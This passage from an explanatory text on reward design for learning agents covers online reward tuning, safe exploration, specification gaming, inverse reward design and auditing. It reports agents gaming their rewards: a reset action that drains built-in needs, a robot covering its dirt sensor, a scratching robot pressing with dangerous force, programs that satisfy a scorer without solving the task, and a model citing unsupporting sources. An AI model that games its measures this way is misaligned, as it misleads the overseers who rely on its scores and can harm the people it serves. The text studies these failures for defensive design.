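*Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, gives several reasons why a fixed policy fails in use: the simulator was wrong, new situations appear, hardware wears out, and people's goals change. A fixed reward can cope with changes that the search included, such as the regular swap of two objects' values in one of Zheng and colleagues' test worlds, but it has difficulty with changes that nobody simulated.

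Metoyer tested the reward that CMA-ES had found for grid puzzles under a mild change and a severe one. On a new puzzle with more doors, agents with this reward averaged a success rate of 0.457 over training, against 0.004 for agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle. A hand-designed reward that specified which key and door mattered did better, at 0.768. For the severe change, Metoyer added a single action to one of the original puzzles. The CMA-ES reward gives the agent points for reducing four built-in "needs", such as the need to see something new, and the added action set all four to zero without penalty. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with the task reward alone.

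The problem did not show in the agents' own reward. Out of a possible 0.640 per episode, they collected 0.637 with the reset action and 0.592 without it. When agent return holds steady or rises while objective return falls, the agent reward no longer suits the world. A designer can notice this only by continuing to measure objective return after the search ends.

In principle, online tuning could correct such a reward, since the objective still measured success properly. Whether it can keep up depends on how fast the world changes. As a simple model, suppose each update closes a fraction $c$ of the gap between a reward weight and its best value, while that best value drifts by $v$ per step. The gap $g$ then settles where

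$$g = (1-c)\,g + v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{v}{c}.$$

With $c = 0.001$ and a drift of 0.0001 per step, the weight stays 0.1 behind, which may be acceptable on a scale from −1 to 1. After a sudden jump, the weight takes about 2,300 steps to close 90% of the gap. If jumps occur every 1,000 steps, the reward always lags well behind. A larger $c$ shortens the delay but makes the weight respond more to noise.

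Online tuning therefore suits slow drift and rare jumps. For fast but predictable changes, searching for a fixed rule that takes the change as an input makes more sense. After a large, lasting change, the designer can add it to the simulator and search again. Adapting only the agent's model may not be enough. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) describes robots that update their model of movement after leaving the simulator but keep their learned reward and value models frozen. It warns that the frozen models can limit performance once they stop distinguishing the best real runs from merely good ones.

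### Learning by acting badly

Sorg calls PGRD's exploration "effectively random". The agent follows the policy its current reward produces, and PGRD learns from what happens without seeking out the situations or rewards it knows least about. If PGRD starts from the objective reward and every goal lies beyond the planning depth, the agent's first actions are random. Sorg contrasts this with algorithms that explore systematically, and asks whether the procedure that tunes the reward might need its own exploration reward.

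A bad action that only wastes a step in a simulated maze may break something on a real machine. At $\tau = 100$, the odds were 148 to 1 against taking the worse of two actions whose planned values differed by 0.05. If that choice came up at each of 5,000 steps, the agent would take the worse action about 34 times. Reducing the rate to one in a million would require a difference of about 0.14, and would still leave a 0.5% chance of one such action in 5,000 steps. The planned values also depend on the reward weights that PGRD is changing. Until the agent has had an accident, the objective reward may contain nothing that would keep those weights at safe values.

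Offline search moves most bad trials into the simulator, but the policies it produces can still be dangerous on the real robot. In the DrEureka experiment where GPT-4 chose how to randomize the simulator's physics without the tested ranges, 15 of the 16 policies made the robot move in jerky, dangerous ways, and many immediately triggered its motor protection.

Ma and colleagues also tried two older methods that choose how to randomize the simulator's physics by repeatedly testing policies on the real robot. Even with the tested ranges to guide them, these methods reached 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second, compared with DrEureka's average of 1.66, and took 10 and 20 hours instead of three. Both methods tuned the physics and not the reward, so the comparison doesn't directly test online reward tuning, but it does show that feedback from a real robot can be too slow and noisy to beat a good guess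 made beforehand.

Frequent protective shutdowns or near misses are reasons to stop tuning. A designer can reduce the danger by starting from a reward found in simulation, keeping the weights within a tested range, and adding a separate controller that blocks forbidden actions whatever the reward. A designer can also leave the reward alone and adapt the policy. *SLowRL* (2026) does this on a real robot, with safety constraints and very restricted changes to the policy. On a jumping task, the average reward rose from −19 to −7 in an hour, while unrestricted fine-tuning levelled off near −15. The paper credits part of the speed to the constraints, so safety measures don't always slow learning.

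### Measuring the objective during use

PGRD can learn only from objective reward that arrives while the agent is running, and actions get less credit for a reward the longer it is delayed. With the trace setting $\beta = 0.9$, an action gets only 0.5% as much credit for a reward 50 steps later as for an immediate one. At $\beta = 0.99$ it gets about 61%, but the gradient is noisier. If the true result takes months to appear, the designer has to use an earlier measure, such as clicks instead of satisfaction, and PGRD then tunes the agent's reward to increase that measure.

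Measurement can also take a lot of work. In Field and colleagues' tests, a person had to put the object back whenever the hand dropped it, and the team tested fewer hand positions than the earlier study they compared against. In the simulator, the score and the rewards could use the object's exact position and speed, which the real hand can't sense. The real hand ran a finished policy, so it didn't need the score or the rewards. Offline search therefore has a considerable advantage when people can judge success in a laboratory but no sensor can judge it in the field.

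A measure that the agent can manipulate is worse than no measure. Suppose a cleaning robot's objective reward comes from a dirt sensor, and covering the sensor produces a perfect reading. PGRD then changes the agent reward to make covering the sensor more likely. A fixed agent reward may also lead the robot to cover the sensor, but it doesn't change to encourage this further. If the measured objective improves but occasional independent checks, such as inspecting the floor, show no improvement, the designer should stop tuning and repair the measurement, since more data of the same kind will only strengthen the behaviour.

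### When the objective itself is wrong

All the remedies so far assume that the designer can recognize good behaviour and has encoded it in the objective. If the objective is wrong, a better search or gradient finds behaviour that exploits the error more effectively. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on rewards for advanced AI, uses the term *specification gaming* for cases where a reward function rewards behaviour clearly contrary to what its programmer wanted.

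*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a recent case in which a language model designed rewards for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. The resulting policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy also did badly on a separate measure of what patients prefer, which did not count toward the score.

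In the same benchmark study, nine of 67 policies scored above 75% on simulated humanoid tasks such as walking and crawling. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated all nine as unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, they hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned similar scores, so the problem was the objective. With only two raters, both of them authors, the study can't establish how common such failures are, but the scripted policies show that these scores don't require walking or crawling in any ordinary sense.

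Checking for known loopholes beforehand prevents some exploits but not all. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a score. One user's run produced a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length", which satisfied the scoring program without solving the problem. Before each run, the system's developers had a second AI check for a list of common exploits. It caught many of them, but new ones still often appeared during runs.

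If the objective can be revised, people can fix exploits when they find them. In language-model training, for example, the objective may be a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade answers. Suppose one criterion gives a point for citing a source, and the model learns to cite sources that don't support its claims. The rubric would keep rewarding this until a trainer revised it to require that the source support the claim. But scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable, so a rising score no longer shows that the model is improving. The trainer also needs a fixed measure that training never uses, such as human ratings of answers to reserved questions.

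#### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design deals with objectives that worked in the situations the designer had in mind but may be wrong elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $\tilde\phi$ the average total of each feature that an agent with those weights collects in training. The probability that the designer's true weights are $w$ is then

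$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ (unrelated to PGRD's trace setting) measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The divisor $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. The evidence is therefore how much better the written reward does in training than the alternatives.

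Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The training environment contained no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The lava weight has no effect on the exponential or on $Z(w)$, so the probabilities of its possible values don't change. The robot can conclude that the written reward contains no information about lava, even if that reward gives lava a weight of zero.

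The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that lava is harmless and a 10% chance that crossing it loses 10 points of reward, while a detour loses 4. Crossing loses 1 point on average, so a robot that plans with averages crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights, so it takes the detour. In their grid-world tests, this robot avoided lava much better than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. But it also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases.

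*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists the information the method needs: the reward the designer chose, the alternatives, and how the agent behaves under each. An offline search records much of this anyway. But it makes more sense to interpret the objective this way than the agent's reward, which also reflects the agent's limits. In Fish-or-Bait, for example, the best reward for an agent with a lifetime of 20,000 steps strongly penalized eating fish. Anyone who assumed that this reward was meant for a near-optimal agent would wrongly conclude that the designer didn't want the agent to eat fish.

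### Auditing fixed and changing rewards

A designer can read a fixed reward and test it before the agent uses it. Metoyer predicted the damage from the reset action this way, before running the experiment. Each of the four needs starts at 0.5, and the reset pays the sum of each need's weight times its squared level. At the start of an episode, this comes to

$$(0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.64,$$

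which is all the reward that an agent can collect in an episode. The calculation needs only four weights, but somebody has to think of the reset first. Metoyer recommends adding such foreseeable exploits to the environments used in the search, so that rewards vulnerable to them score badly.

Searched rewards can be easier to read than human-written ones. The best reward Gemini wrote for the robot hand had 24 lines and 7 variables, compared with 111 lines and 66 variables in the human design. A reward stored in a neural network, like LIRPG's, is much harder to audit, even when it is fixed. An agent's behaviour can also change under a fixed reward if the agent is still learning.

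If the reward keeps changing, approving the starting version isn't enough. To trace a fault, the designer needs a log of every version, with the objective rewards and observations that led to each change. The reward also needs a limit on its total movement, because small updates add up. Even if each update moves a weight by at most 0.001, the weight can cross the whole range from −1 to 1 in 2,000 updates. A limit on the distance from the last approved version prevents this, and going beyond it should require a new review. The agent must not be able to alter the log, the limits or the tuning procedure. *Reward Function Design* points out that it is hard to reason about what an agent will end up trying to do if it can edit its own reward.

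The designer also needs a way to freeze the reward and restore an earlier version. For a planning agent whose model hasn't changed, restoring the old reward weights restores the old behaviour. A learning agent keeps the behaviour it learned under the faulty reward, so the designer must save its policy and value estimates with each approved version of the reward and restore them together. Freezing the reward doesn't correct the objective. A changing reward is easier to correct than a fixed one only if someone notices the fault and changes what the tuning procedure measures.
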